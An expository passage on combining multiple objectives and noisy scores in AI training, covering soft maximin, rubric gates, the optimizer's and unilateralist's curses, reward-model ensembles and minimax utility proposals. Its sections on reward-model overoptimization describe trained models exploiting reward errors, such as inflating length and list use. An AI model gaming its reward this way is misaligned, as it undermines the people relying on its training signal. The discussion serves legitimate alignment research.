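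Another option is to change the rule during training. *Planner-R1* (2025) first rewards the fraction of constraints that a plan satisfies, then puts more weight on satisfying whole categories of constraints, and finally rewards only plans that satisfy everything. According to the paper, all these rewards have the same best policy. That is true if some plan can satisfy every constraint, since it then gets the top score at each stage. If the constraints conflict, the early stages may favor plans that get no reward in the final stage.

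### Thresholds and soft maximin

A designer can also rank the objectives by importance. Under a *lexical ordering*, the second objective matters only when options tie on the first, so if safety ranks above performance, even a tiny gain in safety outweighs any gain in performance. A *thresholded* ordering applies the same rule up to a set level of safety and ignores any safety above it. With a threshold of 0.8, an option with safety 0.8 and performance 0.1 beats one with safety 0.79 and performance 1. But an option with safety 0.8 and performance 0.5 beats one with safety 1 and performance 0.49, because both meet the threshold and the first has higher performance.

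Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, wanted to avoid this jump, partly because a designer may not know the right threshold in advance. They transformed each score and added the results. Their most successful transformation, split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA), was

*f*(*x*) = log(*x* + 1) if *x* is positive,
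*f*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*x*) otherwise.

Gains have diminishing returns, while the penalty for a loss grows exponentially. A gain of 3 adds 1.4 and a loss of 3 subtracts 19.1, so it would take a single gain of about 194 million to offset that loss. Small losses are much easier to offset because the curve is almost straight near 0. For example, a gain of 0.11 is enough to offset a loss of 0.1. The units therefore determine how strict the rule is, and 0 has to mean something definite, such as no harm.

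One of their tests was BreakableBottles, a small simulated world where an agent carries two bottles from one end of a corridor to the other. It can carry both at once, but then it has a 10% chance of dropping one on each tile along the way. A dropped bottle breaks. The agent has one objective for fast delivery and another for keeping bottles off the ground. A separate performance measure, which the agent doesn't see, subtracts 50 points for each bottle left on the ground. With three tiles between the ends, the agent has a 27% chance of dropping at least one bottle if it carries both, so making two trips is safer.

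Smith and colleagues found that SFELLA learned this task faster than a thresholded method. In some runs the thresholded agent stopped improving at deliveries around episode 2,000 and didn't catch up until about episode 4,000. While it was exploring, every way of finishing the task risked breaking the safety threshold, so it avoided finishing. SFELLA performed worse when the researchers coarsely rounded the scores before applying it, which suggests that much of its advantage came from continuous feedback.

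SFELLA's advantage was mostly that it learned faster. By the end of training, both methods did equally well in BreakableBottles, in a version with unbreakable bottles and in a task about closing doors. The thresholded method did better in Sokoban, where an agent has to move a box without pushing it into a corner. SFELLA also struggled in BreakableBottles when the safety rewards were a hundred times larger. A well-chosen threshold can therefore work as well as a smooth rule or better, but faster learning matters if an agent learns in the real world, where its early mistakes do damage.

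### Gates that allow for partial success

Some recent rubrics use a gate with a little tolerance. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, an essential criterion fails if it scores below 0.5 and is partly met if it scores from 0.5 to just under 1. The reward is 0 if any essential criterion fails or if two or more are only partly met. Otherwise, it is the weighted sum of all the criteria. For example, a response with essential scores of (1, 1, 0.5) receives the weighted sum, while responses with (1, 0.5, 0.5) or (1, 1, 0.4) receive 0.

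This tolerance suits short rubrics like those in that study, which averaged about three criteria each in a sample. With thirty essential criteria, two small flaws would still cancel the reward. The gate's standard also varies, because the method first rescales each criterion's scores within a set of answers. If the cutoff for rescaling is 0.5, raw scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 1 become 0, 0.33 and 1, and the middle answer fails because another answer was better.

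Models trained with the full method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average across 15 visual benchmarks than models rewarded only for correct final answers. The study didn't test the gate separately, so the improvement may come from the more detailed criteria or from more reliable checking.

Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-EVAL*, moved further from strictness. Their benchmark has 120 PowerPoint tasks with critical and non-critical checks. An earlier benchmark for web-search agents, Mind2Web 2, gave 0 if any critical check failed. Gandhi and colleagues found that this often gave no credit for real progress, so they used

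max(0, critical average − 0.3 × (1 − non-critical average)).

An attempt that passes two of three critical checks and all the non-critical ones now scores 0.67 instead of 0. Human annotators tested the scoring by making attempts at several intended levels of completion. The rubric scores agreed well with those levels, with a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. The scored category matched the intended one for every attempt without progress and 89% of the perfect ones, but for only 44% of attempts with some progress and 62% of those with significant progress. Gandhi and colleagues don't report the same test for the old gate, so it isn't clear how much the new formula improved agreement.

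The formula measures progress, but it doesn't make critical checks mandatory. An attempt that fails one of ten critical checks and passes everything else scores 0.9, while one that passes all ten and fails every non-critical check scores 0.7. Gandhi and colleagues also report the share of tasks an agent finished with a perfect score. A designer who needs both a learning signal and a strict standard can likewise use a soft score to measure progress and a gate to decide what to accept.

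### Setting the strictness

The best starting point is the lowest acceptable score on each objective. Suppose the delivery robot needs at least 0.4 for battery charge and 0.2 for punctuality, and a score of 0.6 on both would be satisfactory. The rule should rank (0.6, 0.6) above any behavior that falls below either minimum, however high that behavior's other score is. The hardest cases are a battery score just under 0.4 with perfect punctuality, and a punctuality score just under 0.2 with a perfect battery score.

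The designer can then try rules from soft to strict and choose the first that passes. For battery and punctuality scores of (0.4, 1), the average is 0.70 and the geometric mean is 0.63, so both rank the nearly empty battery above the satisfactory behavior. The harmonic mean is 0.57, which is below the satisfactory behavior's 0.6. It also passes the punctuality case, with a value of 0.33, so it is the softest of the three rules that protects both limits. With five objectives, the scores (0.4, 1, 1, 1, 1) have a harmonic mean of 0.77, so the designer needs a *p* of about −4 to bring the result below 0.6.

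If training with the chosen rule produces too few useful rewards, the designer can start with a softer rule and tighten it later, as *Planner-R1* does. If crossing a limit is never acceptable, a gate should also reject any final behavior that crosses it, because a power mean only ranks behaviors and even the best one available may cross the limit.

During training, the designer should watch the worst-met objective as well as the aggregate. Moving from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.45, 0.95) raises the harmonic mean slightly, but it cuts the battery score's margin above its limit of 0.4 from 0.2 to 0.05. If the battery score keeps falling, the designer should lower *p* before the score reaches that limit.

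## Uncertain objectives and noisy scores

A battery score close to its limit may mean that the battery is low or that the gauge is wrong. Suppose the delivery robot has three gauges on one battery, and they read 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. These are three estimates of one objective, so an AND, which combines separate objectives, doesn't apply. If the gauges' errors are independent and as likely to be high as low, the average of 0.6 is a good estimate, and the minimum is usually too low.

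Taking the minimum of battery charge and punctuality makes sense because the robot needs both. The reason to take the minimum of several estimates is different. An optimizer picks the option with the highest score, and that score is usually an overestimate.

### Why the highest score is too high

Suppose two options are equally good, and each score is the true value plus a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is right on average, but the higher of the two isn't. For any two numbers,

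max(*a*, *b*) = (*a* + *b*)/2 + |*a* − *b*|/2.

The first term is right on average. The gap between the scores has a standard deviation of √2, and its average size is √2 × √(2/π), or 1.13. The higher score therefore overstates the option's value by half of that, or 0.56, on average. With five equally good options, the highest score is too high by an average of 1.16, and with ten, by 1.54. The lowest score is too low by the same amounts.

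Real options differ in quality, so picking the highest score still helps. If the true values of ten options also have a standard deviation of 1, the top score is on average 2.18 above the mean, with half of that due to real quality and half to error. Measuring the chosen option again gives an unbiased estimate, because the new error did not affect the choice.

Taking the lowest of several estimates for each option can improve the choice when the estimates for some options are less reliable than for others. Suppose each option has five estimates with normally distributed errors, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for a familiar option and 2 for an unusual one. Taking the minimum lowers their scores by 0.58 and 2.33 on average. The larger reduction helps because the unusual option is more likely to have reached the top by error. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for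 every option, taking the minimum doesn't improve the choice. It lowers every score by 1.16 on average, which doesn't change the ranking, and it is noisier than the average of the five estimates, with a standard deviation of 0.67 compared with 0.45.

The same bias affects a minimum over separate objectives. If ten objectives are all fulfilled to 0.6 and each score has an error of 0.1, the minimum averages about 0.45. For an equally good design scored on two objectives, the minimum averages 0.54. A designer should therefore compare minimums only between candidates scored on the same objectives.

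### Checks that pass or fail

If ten independent checks each wrongly fail 5% of good results, an AND rejects about 40% of good results, the same kind of error as the scorer made when it marked down correct proofs. An OR errs in the other direction, accepting about 40% of the results that are bad in every respect if each check wrongly passes 5% of bad results.

An AND of ten noisy tests almost never admits a result that is bad in several respects, but a result that is bad in only one gets in if one test wrongly passes it and the other nine correctly pass it. If the tests err independently, each passing 5% of bad results and failing 5% of good ones, this happens 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or 3.2%, of the time.

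The best way to reduce wrongful rejections depends on what the checks measure. If all ten test the same thing, the designer can reject a result only when at least two checks fail, which cuts wrongful rejections from 40% to 8.6%. If they test ten mandatory objectives, that rule would accept results that fail one objective. Running each check three times and taking the majority verdict keeps every objective mandatory and cuts wrongful rejections to 7%. This works only if the repeated checks err independently, and a judge model that misapplies a criterion once may well do so again.

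### When several people can act

People can also serve as checks. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine scientists who have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. Nobody is acting selfishly. The group's decision is an OR over its members' judgments, as with a press that any one operator could start.

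In their model, an initiative has a true value *V*, and each of *N* people estimates it with an independent error. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is at most *x*, a person wrongly favors a harmful initiative with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). The probability that at least one person does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If *V* = −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, *p* is 16%. The initiative then goes ahead about 50% of the time with four people and 58% with five.

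Letting anyone veto the initiative reverses the problem, as Bostrom and colleagues point out with the example of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Their model gives these error rates for five people:

| Rule | Harmful initiative (*V* = −1) goes ahead | Good initiative (*V* = 1) is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can start it | 58% | 0.01% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Average of the estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% |
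| All must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

The middle rules do well because all five people are estimating the same number. They would do less well if the five shared a mistaken belief.

People who can't confer can still correct for the unilateralist's curse if each asks what the initiative is worth assuming their own estimate is the highest, since their decision matters only in that case. If true values and errors both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each person should act only on an estimate above 0.54 when there are two people, or above 1 when there are four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* likewise objects to treating the curse as a flaw of collective action in general, since rational agents allow for it. But to make this correction, people need at least a rough idea of how many others could act.

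### Learned values

A system can make the same mistake with its own estimates. In Q-learning, it updates the value of an action using the highest estimated value among the next actions, which tends to be too high. *Maxmin Q-learning* (Lan, Pan and colleagues, 2020) keeps *N* estimates for each action and takes the lowest, since the estimates may be wrong. It then takes the highest of these values across actions, since the system is free to choose any action.

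They calculate the bias for *M* equally good actions whose errors are spread evenly between −*τ* and *τ*. With discount factor γ, it is

γ*τ*(1 − 2*t*), where *t* = *M*! / ((1 + 1/*N*)(2 + 1/*N*) … (*M* + 1/*N*)).

For eight actions, this gives a bias of 0.78γ*τ* with one estimate per action, 0.40γ*τ* with two, −0.06γ*τ* with four and −0.44γ*τ* with eight. Four estimates almost cancel the bias, and using more makes the system too pessimistic.

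But removing the bias isn't always best for learning. Lan and colleagues tested a task in which going right gives a reward of 0, while going left leads to eight actions with very noisy rewards. When those rewards averaged 0.1, making left the better choice, ordinary Q-learning learned fastest. They had expected its overestimates to help by encouraging exploration of the left side. Double Q-learning, which tends to underestimate, settled on a worse policy in that case. When the rewards averaged −0.1, Double Q-learning learned fastest.

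*Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found a similar split in simulated robots. Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues started from TD3, an algorithm that learns two estimates of each value and uses the lower one. The lower estimate equals the average minus half the gap between the two, so they could vary the strictness by changing how much of the gap they subtracted. Subtracting nothing worked better in HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot runs, and subtracting about 0.7 of the gap worked better in Hopper.

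Their own method chose between these two settings before each episode, favoring whichever had recently improved the reward. It matched the better setting on both tasks. With a four-legged robot, it grew more pessimistic until about halfway through training and then more optimistic. But *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that some tasks need moderate pessimism, which this kind of switching did not find. An immediate rise in reward didn't seem to predict how efficiently the system would learn overall.

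### Ensembles of reward models

The problem is worse for language models because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, developers first estimate the reward from data and then optimize it. Training therefore favors answers that the reward model overrates. A common defense is to combine the scores of an *ensemble*, a set of reward models trained for the same purpose.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine the scores of five reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgment. Picking the best of up to 12,500 answers with an ensemble improved the final result by up to about 30% over single reward models, or about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With the wrong labels, the mean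 eventually favored worse answers, while the minimum and the variance penalty didn't. In reinforcement learning, those two rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with human preference data. They first had to set a common zero point for the reward models, because each model's zero is arbitrary and the minimum of their scores would otherwise be meaningless. The mean usually did best or nearly so. The minimum was generally worse than the alternatives, although it slightly beat the mean with smaller reward models on one summarization task.

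How much the models in the ensemble differed mattered more. On that task, summaries produced using the largest single reward models beat the original model's 85.3% of the time. Averaging five reward models that differed only in their final training raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five that differed from the start of pretraining raised it to 90%.

Even the varied ensembles shared errors. After training against the ensemble, about half of the model's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data. Summaries doubled in length. Taking the minimum score can't prevent such errors, because the minimum is low only if at least one reward model gives a low score. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging over a larger ensemble removes independent errors but leaves any bias that its members share.

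### Recent work on pessimistic rewards

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules compared by Coste and colleagues are versions of one formula. They imagine an adversary who can make the rewards worse than the ensemble suggests, but pays more the further it departs from the ensemble's estimates. The resulting reward is

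−*β* log(average of e^(−*r*/*β*)),

where *r* runs over the estimates and *β* sets the price. This is the smooth minimum with a correction that leaves tied scores unchanged. If departures are very expensive, the formula gives the mean, and if they are free, it gives the minimum. If the estimates follow a bell curve, it gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2*β*.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 1 and the other two give it −1:

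| *β* | Full formula | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −0.68 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 |
| Near 0 | −1 | falls without limit |

These estimates are far from a bell curve, so at low *β* the variance penalty drops below even the lowest estimate.

Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version by changing both minus signs to plus. With *β* = 1, it gives 0.81 here, so disagreement raises the reward above the mean. The optimistic version follows from ordinary averaging over uncertainty and the pessimistic one from assuming an adversary, so the mathematics alone doesn't determine which to use. Hahami and colleagues recommend the minimum when a reward model might be arbitrarily wrong, and consider the mean sufficient when a strong KL penalty already keeps the model near its starting point. By default they set *β* equal to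 the strength of that penalty, a choice they acknowledge making for simplicity.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) takes the worst case over a range of reward models around the one that best fits the preference data, and relates this approach to its own penalty against reward hacking. The argument assumes the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. Eisenstein and colleagues had already noted that such methods account for uncertainty from limited data, but not for gaps in what the reward model learned in pretraining.

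Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, don't rely on disagreement at all. They train a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the network predicts badly, the answer is probably unlike those the reward model can judge, so they subtract a penalty from its score. They then picked the best of up to 512 answers from a small Llama model, with these percentages correct:

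| Choose answers by | School math, peak | School math, 512 answers | Mixed reasoning, peak | Mixed reasoning, 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3 | 71.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

Without the penalty, choosing among more answers eventually made the results much worse. On school math, an intermediate penalty weight worked best. With 512 answers, a weight of 0.2 gave 72.5%, a weight of 0.8 gave 81.0%, and ignoring the reward gave 79.8%. On the mixed reasoning tasks, ignoring the reward was best by far, so using the reward model seems to have hurt more than it helped there. How pessimistic to be therefore depends on how much the scores can be trusted. A penalty on unusual answers will also reject some that are unusually good.

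### Uncertainty about what is valuable

A designer may also be unsure what the system should value. A *utility function* gives every outcome a number for how good it is. If a designer has several candidate functions and only one is right, the system needs to satisfy only that one, but the designer doesn't know which one it is.

Taylor's minimax proposal for reduced-impact AI has the AI choose the policy whose lowest expected utility, across all the candidate utility functions, is as high as possible. Each function assigns 0 to the outcome of shutting down immediately, so the AI chooses another policy only if that policy's expected utility is at least 0 under every function. If the candidates include both a function and its negative, the AI can't improve on shutting down, because any policy with positive expected utility under one has negative expected utility under the other.

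The proposal depends on how the designer scales the functions. Suppose plan A scores (2, 1) on two candidates and plan B scores (1.5, 4). B has the higher minimum, 1.5 to 1. If the designer multiplies the second function by 10, which doesn't change how it ranks plans, the scores become (2, 10) and (1.5, 40), and A has the higher minimum. Rescaling preserves the guarantee that no candidate loses, because multiplying by a positive number doesn't change a score's sign, but moving a function's zero would break it. If one function scored far below the others from the start, the AI would focus on raising that one.

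The AI can still learn under this rule. Suppose one outcome scores 5 on the first function and 0 on the second, another scores 0 on the first and 5 on the second, and a compromise scores 3 on both. Without evidence, the AI picks the compromise. If a signal identifies the right function 75% of the time, following it has an expected score of 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 whichever function is right. This beats the compromise's 3, so the AI follows the signal. It needs no prior probabilities for the two functions. But the guarantee applies only to expected results given the AI's information, so the designers must also tell it everything relevant that they know.

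### Armstrong's objection

*Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* argues for a weighted mix of the candidates instead. Armstrong divides the variables that might matter into three kinds. *Tradable* variables add value in proportion to their size, so a gain in one can make up for a loss in another. *Necessary* variables, such as the existence of conscious minds, cancel all the tradable value if they aren't positive. *Potentially disastrous* variables, such as suffering, do rapidly growing harm if they go negative. The utility is

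(sum of tradable variables) × (1 if every necessary variable is positive, otherwise 0) − (sum of e^(−*v*) over the disastrous variables *v*).

The AI has a list of variables of each kind, but the lists don't show which ones count. Suppose *n* of the *N* variables on the necessary list are truly necessary. The mix averages the utility over every possible selection, so letting one listed variable go negative loses a share *n*/*N* of the tradable value. The minimum takes the utility under the worst selection, which amounts to treating every listed variable as necessary. An AI using the minimum therefore won't risk any of 10²⁴ listed variables, even if only one is truly necessary.

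The two rules differ much less for disastrous variables. The mix multiplies the penalty by the share of listed variables that count, but the penalty grows exponentially as the variable falls. If that share is one tenth, a further fall of 2.3 in the variable brings the penalty back to its full size.

The minimum does worst when something has already gone wrong. Suppose the tradable variables add up to 1,000,000, and one of ten possibly necessary variables is negative. Only one of the ten is actually necessary, so the situation is worth 900,000 under the mix. Leaving aside the disastrous variables, it is worth 0 under the minimum. Suppose the AI can then reduce the tradable total to 1 in exchange for a one-in-a-billion chance of making the negative variable positive. This trade lowers the value under the mix to about 0.9, but raises the value under the minimum from 0 to a billionth, so an AI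 using the minimum would accept it. It would do the same if the tradable total were a trillion, so there is no limit to what it would give up. Leximin doesn't help, since it also puts any improvement in the worst case ahead of everything else.

Armstrong then argues that any good reason for using the minimum can also be used to improve the mix. If the mix goes wrong in some situation, the designer can ask how bad that is and how much it would be worth giving up to avoid it, then include the answers in the mix. Armstrong says this argument is "not fully proven" and grants that people may misjudge their own preferences so badly that the minimum is safer in practice.

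The mix can also lead to extreme risks. In the same example, sacrificing one of ten healthy variables has a 10% chance of destroying all the tradable value, so under the mix it is worthwhile if the tradable total rises by more than 11.1%. Sacrificing nine of the ten is worthwhile if the total rises more than tenfold, even though everything would then be worthless with 90% probability. Both rules go to extremes here partly because the tradable total has no upper limit. If the total were instead a fulfillment already at 0.9, it could rise by at most 11.1%, so sacrificing even one variable would gain nothing under the mix.

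*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* makes a more general objection to the mix. The weight on the true utility function sets the rate at which the AI trades it against the others, but doesn't guarantee it any share of the results. If that weight is below one half, strong optimization might sacrifice the true function completely to increase the others. Armstrong replied in the comments that this assumes losses are proportional to resources. If the true function falls steeply when something essential is lost, an AI optimizing the mix will usually avoid that loss. The essay also warns that the true function may not be among the candidates. Taking the minimum has the same problem, because it can't protect a value that nobody listed.

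### Hazards that an opponent has placed

A comment on *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* defends worst-case reasoning with an example about landmines. A vehicle must cross ground where an opponent has hidden a limited number of mines, and every route passes places where a mine could be. The driver can't predict the opponent but knows the opponent wants the vehicle to hit a working mine. The driver should therefore look for the worst probability distribution over placements, because the opponent will choose it. The commenter suggests this resembles the minimum more than the mix.

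A small version of the game supports half of this. Suppose a safe trip is worth 12 on the short road and 6 on the long road, and the opponent has one mine that always works. A driver who gives each road even odds of being mined values the short road at 6 and the long one at 3, and so always takes the short road. An opponent who expects this will mine the short road every time. The driver's weighted mix fails because the odds of a road being mined depend on the driver's choice.

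But a plain minimum over placements fails too, because each road is worth 0 if it is mined, so both get the same score. The best policy is to take the short road one third of the time and the long road two thirds. This averages 4 wherever the mine is, since the average is (2/3) × 6 if the mine is on the short road and (1/3) × 12 if it is on the long one. The opponent also does best by randomizing, placing the mine on the short road two thirds of the time. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) finds the same pattern in a problem of learning from data, where an imagined adversary does best by randomizing between a useless signal and a weakly informative one.

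Armstrong could answer that the driver should include the opponent's odds in the mix. With the right odds, both roads are worth 4, which is the correct value of the game. But this gives the driver no reason to randomize, and a driver who always takes the same road will soon drive over the mine. So the claim that the mix can account for any good argument for the minimum is true of the value of the choice but not of the policy. A designer facing an opponent also needs to model how the opponent will respond.

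How much this matters depends on where the errors come from. Someone trying to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions is a true opponent. Reward models are an intermediate case, because nobody planted their errors, but training searches for them, which Eisenstein and colleagues call a "semi-adversarial dynamic." Uncertainty about which variables are necessary usually doesn't involve an opponent, so Armstrong's example, where using the minimum means giving up a million to gain a billionth, matters more there than the landmines.
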